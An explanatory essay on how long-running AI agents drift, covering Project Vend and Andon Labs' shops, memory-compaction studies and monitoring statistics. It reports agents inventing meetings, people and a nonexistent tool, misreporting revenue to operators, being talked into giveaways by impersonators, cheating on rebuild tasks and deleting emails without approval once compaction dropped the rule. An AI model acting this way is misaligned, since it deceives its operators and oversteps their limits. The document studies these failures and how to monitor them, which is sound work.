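On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's home in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

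Claudius recovered without an engineer's help. It worked out that it was April Fools' Day, then wrote in its notes about a meeting that never took place, where security told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius told employees this story and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

Claudius returned to normal by adopting a new false belief, which was now in its notes. Anthropic does not say whether anyone deleted the entry. If it stayed, Claudius could have read it in a later session as the record of a real meeting. An operator who checks only whether the agent is behaving normally again would miss the false entry.

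People noticed the episode quickly because the claims were absurd. An invented delivery date would have been much harder to spot.

### What the second phase changed

Anthropic published its report on phase two, *Project Vend* (2025), that December. By then the business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

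In the meantime, the engineers had moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, and given it new instructions. They had added software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always showed each item's cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The agent also worked with two other AI agents, one that designed merchandise and a "CEO" called Seymour Cash. The engineers made these changes at various times, and Anthropic acknowledges that there was no clean break between the phases.

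Anthropic believes that one of the most effective changes was to make the agent follow a procedure. Before quoting a price and delivery time for a new product, it had to check both with its research tools. The quoted prices became higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic.

The CEO's results were less clear. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. If the shop had been giving up $100 a week in discounts and $50 in refunds, and the average size of each stayed the same, discounts would fall to $20 but refunds would rise to $150, increasing the total from $150 to $170. Someone who tracked only discounts would have called the CEO a success. Anthropic thinks the business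 may have made money in spite of the CEO.

The CEO's own reports were also an unreliable source of figures. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The error is small, but the cash register would be a better source than the agent's summary.

Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had chatted all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence". As with MoveCare's robots, problems arose when there was little work and nobody was watching. Stricter instructions eventually stopped these conversations.

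People also had to intervene in the agents' dealings with customers. The agents were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee who happened to be reading the chat told them that an obscure 1958 US law bans such contracts. In another case, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted for a particular name for the CEO. Claudius then announced that a staff member named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

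### How staff monitored seven machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit by August 2025, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened.

Staff read almost every conversation with customers. The agents produced too much other output for people to read, such as their reasoning and their messages to each other, so separate language models checked it in short, overlapping stretches and reported anything obviously harmful. A short stretch is often not enough to tell whether a statement is true, so the company also periodically had a model read much longer stretches.

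One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "happy hour" and sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 from that credit. When someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent request for guidance. In the request, the agent reported costs of about $493,000 and revenue of $40, but still listed the customer's $1,000 as a "major cash injection". The orders were cancelled as a result of the request, but anyone relying on it would have thought the agent had received $1,000 that the customer had apparently never paid.

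In the same conversations, the agent began every message with scores for the customer's trust and business value. It did this because one customer had asked it to, and it in effect treated that request as a standing instruction for dealing with everyone else. Andon Labs found that it seemed to prioritize raising these scores over profit.

Agents also made false statements about their own work. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When an employee questioned it, the agent invented the tool's name and settings, and it never admitted that the tool did not exist. Andon Labs finds it hard to tell deception from forgetting, because an agent may give wrong information after the correct information has dropped out of its context window. Checking the agent's list of available tools can show whether such a claim is true, but not why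 the agent made it.

The agents drifted most clearly in their language. Many models wrote more grandiosely the longer they exchanged messages with themselves or each other. In one case, Andon Labs' staff, who handled refunds by hand, did not respond to refund requests for a while. The CEO agent described the delay as a nuclear apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks in the same style. In extreme cases, agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Andon Labs gives examples but no measurements, so the speed of the change is unknown. Other behaviour was stable. Over several months, the company saw no operations agent try to overrule or get around the CEO agent.

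The strongest protection was a simple rule that a person had to complete every purchase. The agents originally saw only the names of Slack users, so pranksters copied an employee's profile and convinced an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through. Like the force limit on Google's waste-sorting robots, the rule worked even when the agent's judgement was wrong.

### A store and a café in 2026

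Andon Labs then had agents run whole businesses. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff.

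Luna also wrote an attendance policy. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna only issued warnings and arranged extra training, because it had lost track of its policy. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

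This looks like a retrieval failure. The policy was apparently still in storage, but nothing prompted the agent to look it up when a worker arrived late. A rule that opened the policy after every late arrival might have helped, but a larger memory would not have.

By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that average loss of about $8,000 a month over five months, the remaining money would run out around the following spring, well before the end of the three-year lease, though opening a shop involves one-time costs.

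Felix Carson, a clerk there, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it. To avoid leaving the sales floor unattended, Carson sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back. These are small human corrections, like the caregiver's in the Barcelona nursing home. Unless someone records them, the agent's log will contain only its instructions to staff. Carson nevertheless called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

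Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers". That description is hard to reconcile with the dismissal, which people prompted and then approved.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 within about a month. Mona arranged the electricity, the internet and a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered bread too late.

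Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. This could explain repeat orders, but some of the strangest orders seem to have other causes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week of inventory, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. A longer memory would not have prevented these errors of judgement. The order history could test Petersson's explanation for the repeat orders. If it is correct, duplicates should become more common once the original order has left the context window.

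The staff noticed the odd orders because they had to unpack them. They displayed the items to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The shelf was a joke, but it was also a record of errors that didn't depend on the agent's memory.

### Why one run is not enough

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* says the café is billed as a "controlled experiment", but there is only one café. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same agent could do well one month and badly the next with nothing else changed. Nobody can rerun a month in a real shop to check whether the result was due to chance.

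Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, can start many runs from the same point. In the first results, published in early 2025, even the models that usually made a profit had some runs that collapsed. One Claude model tried to contact the FBI. Those models are now several generations old, so their failure rates do not apply to current ones, but agents still need to be tested over repeated runs.

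If an old agent collapses in 40% of runs and a new one in 10%, an operator who tries each once has a 36% chance of seeing the old one fail and the new one succeed (0.4 × 0.9). There is a 58% chance that both succeed or both fail, which would suggest no difference, and a 6% chance that the new one fails and the old one succeeds. With 50 runs of each, the operator would expect a clear difference, with about 20 collapses from the old agent and five from the new one.

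A simulation also lets researchers change the model and keep everything else the same. But Anthropic says simulations are limited in how well they predict what happens in the real world. Vending-Bench can measure how often an agent fails under conditions its designers thought of, so it would include a case like the onion contract only if they had thought of it.

### Four explanations for a change in behaviour

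An agent's behaviour can change when the operator replaces the model, someone edits its instructions, its memory builds up, or users put it under different pressure. All four could have contributed to the better results in Project Vend's second phase, along with the new tools and AI colleagues. Their effects can't be separated in the overall figures. Some individual episodes are more informative because fewer things changed at once.

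The agents' eagerness to please probably doesn't come from any one model or set of instructions. Andon Labs saw it in all its agents, across six models. Seymour Cash and Claudius shared a model but had different roles and instructions, and both gave away money. Newer models may still be less prone to it, but Project Vend can't show that, because the instructions and tools changed along with the models.

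The best evidence that editing the instructions helped is that the all-night conversations stopped. Anthropic attributes this to stricter prompts, which is plausible because the edits targeted a specific behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the company had given the dates of the edits and the model changes.

Luna recommended dismissing the worker after people told it to search for the forgotten policy and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. The recommendation could have come from recalling the policy, but an agent inclined to please might also have read the question as a hint. Asking Luna only to read the policy aloud, and then waiting, would have been a better test.

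User pressure affects how an agent performs, but it is hard to measure because users change too. Anthropic's employees grew tired of pushing Claudius for discounts, partly because they had moved on to other tricks, so a drop in discounts could mean that the agent had become firmer or that fewer people were asking. Dividing the number of discounts by the number of requests would have helped distinguish the two. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot, their machine went bankrupt after they talked it into giving away its entire stock. The office shop's better results may therefore have depended partly on its customers.

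Anthropic mentions no change of model or instructions on 31 March, so such a change is unlikely to have triggered the identity confusion, although the model and instructions themselves may have made the agent vulnerable to it. The remaining possible causes are the accumulated record, the conversations that day, and chance. These soon became hard to separate, because once the agent had mentioned Sarah, the false claim was part of the record that the model read on its next call. Causes also became mixed in the case of the customer who asked for trust scores, where pressure from a user turned into a lasting habit.

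An operator who keeps dated copies of the instructions and notes can test each explanation separately on copies of the agent that can't spend money or contact customers.

| Suspected cause | What to change in the copy | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | Go back to the old model | Instructions, notes and user messages |
| Edited instructions | Restore the old instructions | Model, notes and user messages |
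| Accumulated memory | Load the notes from before the change | Model, instructions and user messages |
| User pressure | Use messages from an earlier, quieter week | Model, instructions and notes |

Each version needs several runs, and the causes can interact. For example, a new model may follow an old note that the previous model ignored. Restoring either the previous model or an earlier version of the notes would then remove the problem. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports such a test for its shops.

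Running different models at the same time is another way to avoid comparing one month with another. In the AI Village, several models work in public on common goals, so they face the same events in the same week. But they read each other's messages, and one model can build on another's mistake, so their results are not independent.

### A persistent agent that controls robots

PHILIA, a system from the robot maker Astribot, combines a language-model agent with robots. Jin, Huang and colleagues built it on OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and tested it with Astribot's S1 robots (*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots*, 2026).

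The assistant handles conversation, planning and long-term memory but does not steer the robots. Each robot has a gateway, a program that publishes a list of what the robot can do, such as look at a scene or drive to a named place. The assistant picks an item from the list, and the robot's own software handles the movement and the immediate safety checks. Before a robot moves, the system checks that the user has permission, that any required confirmation has been received, and that the robot is ready. Each robot can do only one movement task at a time, and a stop command affects only the robot it names.

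The assistant keeps OpenClaw's text-file memory. In one demonstration, a user mentioned usually having sandwiches and espresso for breakfast, and the assistant later retrieved this to guide a robot's task. The stored preference only shapes the plan, and the robot still has to look at what is on the table.

The robot's position gets a stricter check than the assistant's memory. Every time the navigation software restarts, an operator drives the robot to a fixed physical point, which the software uses to line up the robot's movements with the saved map, much like the reference check at the STRANDS charging dock. Jin and colleagues describe nothing similar for the text files that store the assistant's memory. If the user gave up coffee and nobody updated the entry, the robot could keep fetching espresso even with perfect localisation, and its task log would record each trip as a success.

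The main experiment compared how well seven language models turned 483 requests in Chinese and English into the right robot commands. Claude Opus 4.6, the model the team chose, picked the right capability for 91.9% of 198 robot requests (about 16 errors). It sent the robots no command in all 115 cases that did not concern them. When a user named a particular robot, it identified the right one in 83.1% of 65 cases (about 11 errors), and in a home with two robots, such an error could set the wrong one moving.

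The team could rerun these requests after the model changes, as Google's team did with its recreated waste scenes. However, this would not reveal problems that build up in the memory files unless the test also loaded those files.

Despite its title, the paper contains no data on long-term reliability, such as running time, number of interventions or rate of recovery from failures. Jin and colleagues list long-term reliability and recovery in daily use as questions for future work.

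## How stored memory changes an agent's behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same, because the text the model reads changes from call to call. That text includes memory files and summaries of earlier work, and either can go wrong without triggering an alert. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, point out that information can be lost between two steps while every component still reports success.

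### Semantic, procedural and goal drift

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* distinguishes three kinds of memory drift. One is semantic drift, the gradual distortion of stored facts, mainly through repeated summarising. In the paper's example, the agent's record of a user changes from liking mildly spicy food to liking spicy food, then to loving very spicy food, and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings.

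Repeated summarising can also remove a condition from an instruction. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent how to handle refunds.

| Version | Text in the agent's memory |
|---|---|
| Original | Refund orders under £50 without asking, unless the customer has already had a refund this year. In that case, ask Priya. |
| First summary | Refund orders under £50. Ask Priya about customers with earlier refunds. |
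| Second summary | Refund orders under £50. Priya can help with difficult customers. |
| Third summary | Refund orders under £50. |

Each version looks like a reasonable shortening of the one before, so someone who compared only neighbouring versions might approve all three. But the agent will now refund the same customer every week. Nothing in the third summary shows that a condition is missing, so the mistake lasts until somebody checks the original.

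Procedural drift is a decline in an agent's working methods as it repeats a poor one, such as a saved workaround it no longer needs. Each success seems to confirm that the saved steps are right. Luo and colleagues report that agents strongly tend to follow past successes, and that even a corrected record of an old task can cause errors if the new situation differs slightly. Counting the steps per task would reveal a workaround that is slow but succeeds, which would not appear in a log of failures.

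Goal drift occurs when biases that have built up in an agent's memory move it away from its original instructions. The vending agent that put a customer's trust scores ahead of profit may be an example. Experimental evidence for goal drift is thinner. The paper's definition cites *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), whose results come from a simulation.

### Rules that disappear in compaction

Researchers have tested the loss of instructions during compaction much more thoroughly. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in which an agent deleted Summer Yue's emails. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but take no action until told. Once the record exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the program compacted it. A scripted message then prompted the agent to continue but did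 not approve any deletion.

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. Only 25 of the summaries still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%).

Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions from 30 to 13. It may not have helped more because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam, and repeating the instruction doesn't correct that change.

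Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Some harmless work followed, and then a request the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. With the full record, no model broke a rule. After one compaction of the record, models broke the rule in 30% of 189 sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

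When the models had never received a rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, so compaction undid much of the rule's effect. Chen adds that some models took the forbidden action more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule. The clearest case is DeepSeek, which did so in 59% of sessions after compaction and 37% without the rule. Those rates are about 16 and 10 sessions out of 27, so chance could explain the difference.

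Chen edited the summaries to test whether the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary. The model also never broke the rule with a long uncompacted record, although that record was 5,900 tokens, which is short for real agents.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 sessions, but the gap is large. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for writing summaries could change what the agent does without changing the model that makes the decisions.

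Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or an English-only policy, but by only six points for norms that models often follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 points when it was in a memory entry. A rule in the system prompt, which the program did not compact, kept its full effect. Over four rounds of compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78%.

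### How many instructions survive

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted safety rules from 20 real agent configurations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the prompt from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. After one round 53% of the rules remained, and after five rounds 10% did. The loss slowed somewhat after the first round, with an average of about 66% of the remaining rules surviving each later round. If every round had kept only 53%, 4% would have remained after five.

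Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave several large commercial models programming and research tasks that took hours. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and deriving work from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the prompt for a summary explicitly requested constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Part of the increase over time may come from a changing mix of models, because models that summarised more often produced more of the later summaries.

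The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw in this test started before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain it. The cheating may instead have led the agent to leave the rules out, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to put it in a summary.

The share of instructions that survive one compaction varies greatly between experiments.

| Experiment | What had to survive | Share that survived |
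|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inserted instructions | 15 different instructions in long records | 17% |
| Chen, 81 sessions scored by three models | One rule, in a very short summary | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | The instruction to wait for approval | 25% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules from real configurations | 53% |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding programs | Three rules against cheating | 69% |
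| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 269 instructions from users | 81% |

The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Wang and colleagues built many of their records by joining separate conversations, about 128 per record in the chat data, so a summariser could easily treat an early instruction as part of a conversation that had ended. Fewer instructions also survived in longer records. In one data set, the share was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as records grew towards 100,000.

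The 81% figure overstates how well safety rules survive summarization, because it includes many descriptions of what to build. Summaries lost only 6% of these descriptions, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries to support the next step. An agent can also tell from a half-finished program what it is building, but not that it should stay away from a certain folder.

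### Keeping rules out of the summary

A simple protection is to store the rules separately and add them back word for word after each compaction. In Chen's main test, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and used only about 47 tokens. The agents did not become overcautious, completing 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full record.

To find the rules, Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting instruction to a list. The list kept 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions, but the method would miss a rule that reached the agent through a file or another program.

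Zerhoudi and colleagues instead sort every line of memory by how much of it can safely be lost. A note about yesterday's work can be deleted, a command can be reworded if it still does the same thing, and a safety rule has to stay intact. Some safety rules look like facts. "Patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no instruction, but an agent that loses the line might recommend amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The sorting program therefore uses a language model to judge whether removing a line could make some action unsafe. With this approach, 96% of safety rules survived five rounds.

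*CliffCompaction* (2026) instead avoids summaries of summaries. Each compaction covers only the latest stretch of work and discards the previous summary. This prevents the gradual distortion in the refund example, but an instruction from the first hour survives only if the agent's later work happens to repeat it.

### Preferences applied where they do not belong

Memory can cause trouble even when every entry is accurate. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that apply a user's personal preferences to unrelated professional work. In one scenario, the agent's memory includes a note that the user skims novels. When the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

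The researchers built 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits and seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The traits were impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. Each model handled every scenario five times with no memories about preferences, five times with neutral ones and five times with biased ones. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length and style but revealed no relevant trait.

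The measure counts the settings in a tool request that affect performance, safety, security or legal compliance. The degradation rate is the share of these settings that change from their value without memories to a worse one:

r = number of critical settings that got worse ÷ number of critical settings

If two of a request's four critical settings get worse, r is 0.5. Tool drift is the rate with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones. Subtracting the neutral rate removes changes due to chance or to the mere presence of extra text.

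Biased memories led to higher rates than neutral memories in all eight models. The rates ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones, and the difference ranged from 0.33 to 0.78.

These figures describe a worst case. An automated process made up to four attempts at rewriting each scenario to maximise drift in one model, GPT-5.2, and kept the strongest version. Dabas and colleagues state that the benchmark measures how susceptible agents are, not how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so the scenarios do not just exploit that model's quirks.

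The memories also shared some words with the tools' settings, such as "quick", which could explain part of the effect. To test this, the team replaced each scenario's memories with those from another scenario that had the same trait but no shared wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. Drift therefore occurs without shared words, though they matter a great deal for some models.

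Tool drift can be sudden, despite its name. It appears as soon as the program loads the memories, and a small proportion of biased entries can produce nearly the full effect. An operator looking for a slow decline could miss it, because the agent may get worse all at once on the day it saves a biased entry, such as a remark about novels.

Drift also persisted with three widely used memory programs that automatically select what to store and retrieve. These programs often removed the personal context, so a comment about reading habits could become a general preference for speed. The model then had no information showing that the preference was irrelevant.

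To see whether real tools have vulnerable settings, the researchers scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608. They then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made public a software project containing code subject to health privacy law. If the two samples are representative, roughly 840 of the 6,062 tools are vulnerable (84% of 608 plus 6% of 5,454), and the scan missed more than a third of them.

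### Why tool drift happens and why the defences fell short

Dabas and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open model whose internal activity they could record. They filled in a tool request up to a critical setting, so that the model's next token decided the outcome. They told the model outright to be impatient, then to be the opposite, and used the average difference in its internal activity as a direction representing impatience. They did the same for the other traits.

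Biased memories pushed the model's activity in the same direction as the outright instruction, although they contained no instruction. The researchers then pushed the activity the opposite way in 66 scenarios where the model had chosen a worse setting. This restored the right setting in 49 of them (74%), which is good evidence that the direction helps cause the error. The model also gave more weight to the memories and less to the user's request and the tool description. Replacing shared words with synonyms reduced drift only from 0.331 to 0.237. These results come from one model, and the others may work differently.

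One of the two defences the team tested was a system prompt that told GPT-5.4 to judge whether each memory was relevant and ignore any that weren't. The prompt reduced the degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07. If a biased memory works like an instruction to the model, a second instruction to ignore it may only partly cancel its effect.

The other defence was a separate, smaller model that removed irrelevant memories before the agent could read them. It removed every biased memory in the benchmark, but the benchmark's personal and professional topics were completely separate. The researchers then tried it on 50 harder cases. In one, a memory that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics matters for planning meals, because it suggests the user is vegetarian. On these cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through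 10% of the irrelevant ones, so it would make a personal assistant noticeably less useful.

Dabas and colleagues suspect that models are rewarded during training for personalising their answers and rarely penalised for overdoing it. They suggest adding cases of excessive personalisation to the training data. Until then, an operator can choose the most important settings instead of leaving them to the agent, for instance by always requiring the comprehensive check.

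### A distance measure and a missing "not"

The distance measure in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* has a short formula:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the agent's current memory, K is the trusted record, and E converts each into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of the two lists, sim, is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a δ of 0 means no measured drift.

A simplified example shows how little a serious error may move this number. Suppose a memory has 100 lines on unrelated topics, and E is the average of the lists for each line. The line "Do not delete messages without approval" loses the word "not", and the new line has a similarity of 0.9 to the old one.

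| Change to the memory | δ |
|---|---|
| One line loses the word "not" | 0.001 |
| Someone deletes ten outdated log entries | 0.051 |

The harmless clean-up moves the measure about 50 times as far as the dangerous error, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the missing "not" would go off constantly. Real conversion models don't simply average lines, so the exact numbers would differ, but any single score for a large memory gives little weight to one word. Checking each rule separately works better. Zerhoudi and colleagues' software extracts the prohibition and its object from every safety rule and looks for both in the compacted text. If either is missing, it restores the original rule or marks the memory as unsafe.

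The framework in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* also regularly corrects the memory against an append-only record. If each summary adds an error of at most 0.01, the total error after 100 summaries could reach 1. With a correction after every ten summaries, it could reach only 0.1, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. This calculation holds if errors are small and add up, but a summary that drops a single condition can do all the damage in one step.

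Two other parts of the framework could cause problems of their own. One rejects any new entry that contradicts a protected fact, which might stop the agent from recording a user's new address, as the paper acknowledges. The other gives less weight to entries that the agent has not used for a while:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry, and η and κ control how fast the weight falls. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, an entry unused for 90 days has a weight of 5%. That suits an old lunch preference, but a rule about product recalls may go unused for years and still be essential. The paper offers the framework as design principles, with hypotheses for others to test, and reports no experiments.

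### A 42% fall that nobody observed

Rath's *Agent Drift* reports a 42% fall in task success, based on 847 simulated workflows in which groups of agents work together on office automation, financial analysis or compliance checks. The simulations cover three to 18 months of simulated time. None of the data came from deployed agents, and Rath calls the results projected.

The simulation gives each system a stability score based on 12 measures, such as how consistently it uses its tools and how often people have to step in. Rath compares systems that score below 0.70 with systems that score above 0.85. Task success is 50.6% in the unstable group and 87.3% in the stable one, which makes the unstable group's rate 36.7 percentage points, or 42%, lower. This compares groups sorted by score, so it does not mean that a typical agent loses 42% of its success over time.

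Some of the comparison is also circular. Human interventions are more than three times as common in the unstable group, but the intervention rate is part of the score used to assign systems to that group. The score compares each system with its own first 20 interactions, so an agent could lose points for finding a better way of working.

Rath reports very small p-values, but in a simulation these depend on how many runs the researcher chooses and don't show whether the assumptions are realistic. The paper does not give the assumptions that determine how fast the agents decline, so readers can't judge how much of the result comes from those assumptions. It also describes one group of measures as declining fastest, by 46%, and another as the most resilient, though it declined by 45%.

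In the same simulation, systems with a separate long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability than those that relied on the conversation alone. This result is more encouraging but deserves equal caution. The simulation is not evidence of how quickly real agents get worse, or whether they do, though Rath's list of things to monitor may still be useful.

### Evidence that agents stay stable or improve

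Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the outputs of three smaller models drifted from those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, during a conversation. At each turn, they compared each model's probabilities for possible next tokens with GPT-4.1's. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing with every turn.

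Reminding the models of the user's goal usually lowered that level. For the smallest Llama model, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. To get these estimates, the team fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change = a + b × current divergence

The stable level is where the change is zero, at −a/b. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards that level. But random fluctuation around a fixed average also produces a negative b, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one. The data are therefore good evidence against runaway drift in these conversations, but weaker evidence for a corrective force. One of the two tests lasted only eight turns, and neither involved compaction or memory from earlier sessions.

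Salle and colleagues tested agents on much longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the program compacted their records early or late, and GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 on reproducing research papers with early compaction, compared with about 0.60 with later compaction. Newer models may write better summaries or resume the task more easily after compaction, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

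Discarding old material can help an agent. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. But timing matters. In an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a summary at a fixed interval interrupted the agent's reasoning and erased four facts the agent had already verified, so it had to guess.

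Keeping the full record is not a reliable alternative. When Salle and colleagues saved it to a file that the agent could consult, no model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Luo and colleagues cite research in which letting memory grow without limit made agents perform worse, because old errors spread to new tasks.

Scores stayed stable in Salle and colleagues' tests partly because the goal never changed and the agents could reread their own files after each compaction. A personal assistant has fewer such files, since much of what it needs to know is in things the user once said. The scores also measured the finished work, so they stayed steady while the rules against cheating disappeared from the summaries.

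## Monitoring a long-running agent with methods from robotics

An operator of a persistent agent can adapt the methods the robots' operators used, which were reference points, regular resets, counts of failed attempts, nightly summaries and calls to users. Suppose an agent handles 500 customer requests a week for an online shop and gets 2% of them wrong, for instance by refunding an order that doesn't qualify. The owner wants to find out quickly if the error rate rises to 4%.

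The owner can't rely on the agent to report whether it succeeded. Better sources are payment records, repeat complaints from customers, and human checks of a random sample of finished requests.

### How many tasks it takes to notice a change

The simplest method is to compare the failure rates of two periods. The number of tasks needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

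where p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 2% to 4%, n is about 1,140, or more than two weeks of requests before the change and another two weeks after it.

Missed failures make this harder. If staff notice only half of them, the observed rates are 1% and 2%, and the comparison needs about 2,300 requests in each period. Repeating the comparison also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each comparison has a 5% risk of one, twelve independent comparisons a year have a 46% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²).

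### A running total of the evidence

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every task rather than at the end of a period. Surgery was the first major field to use the version for yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026). Hospitals used it to check whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

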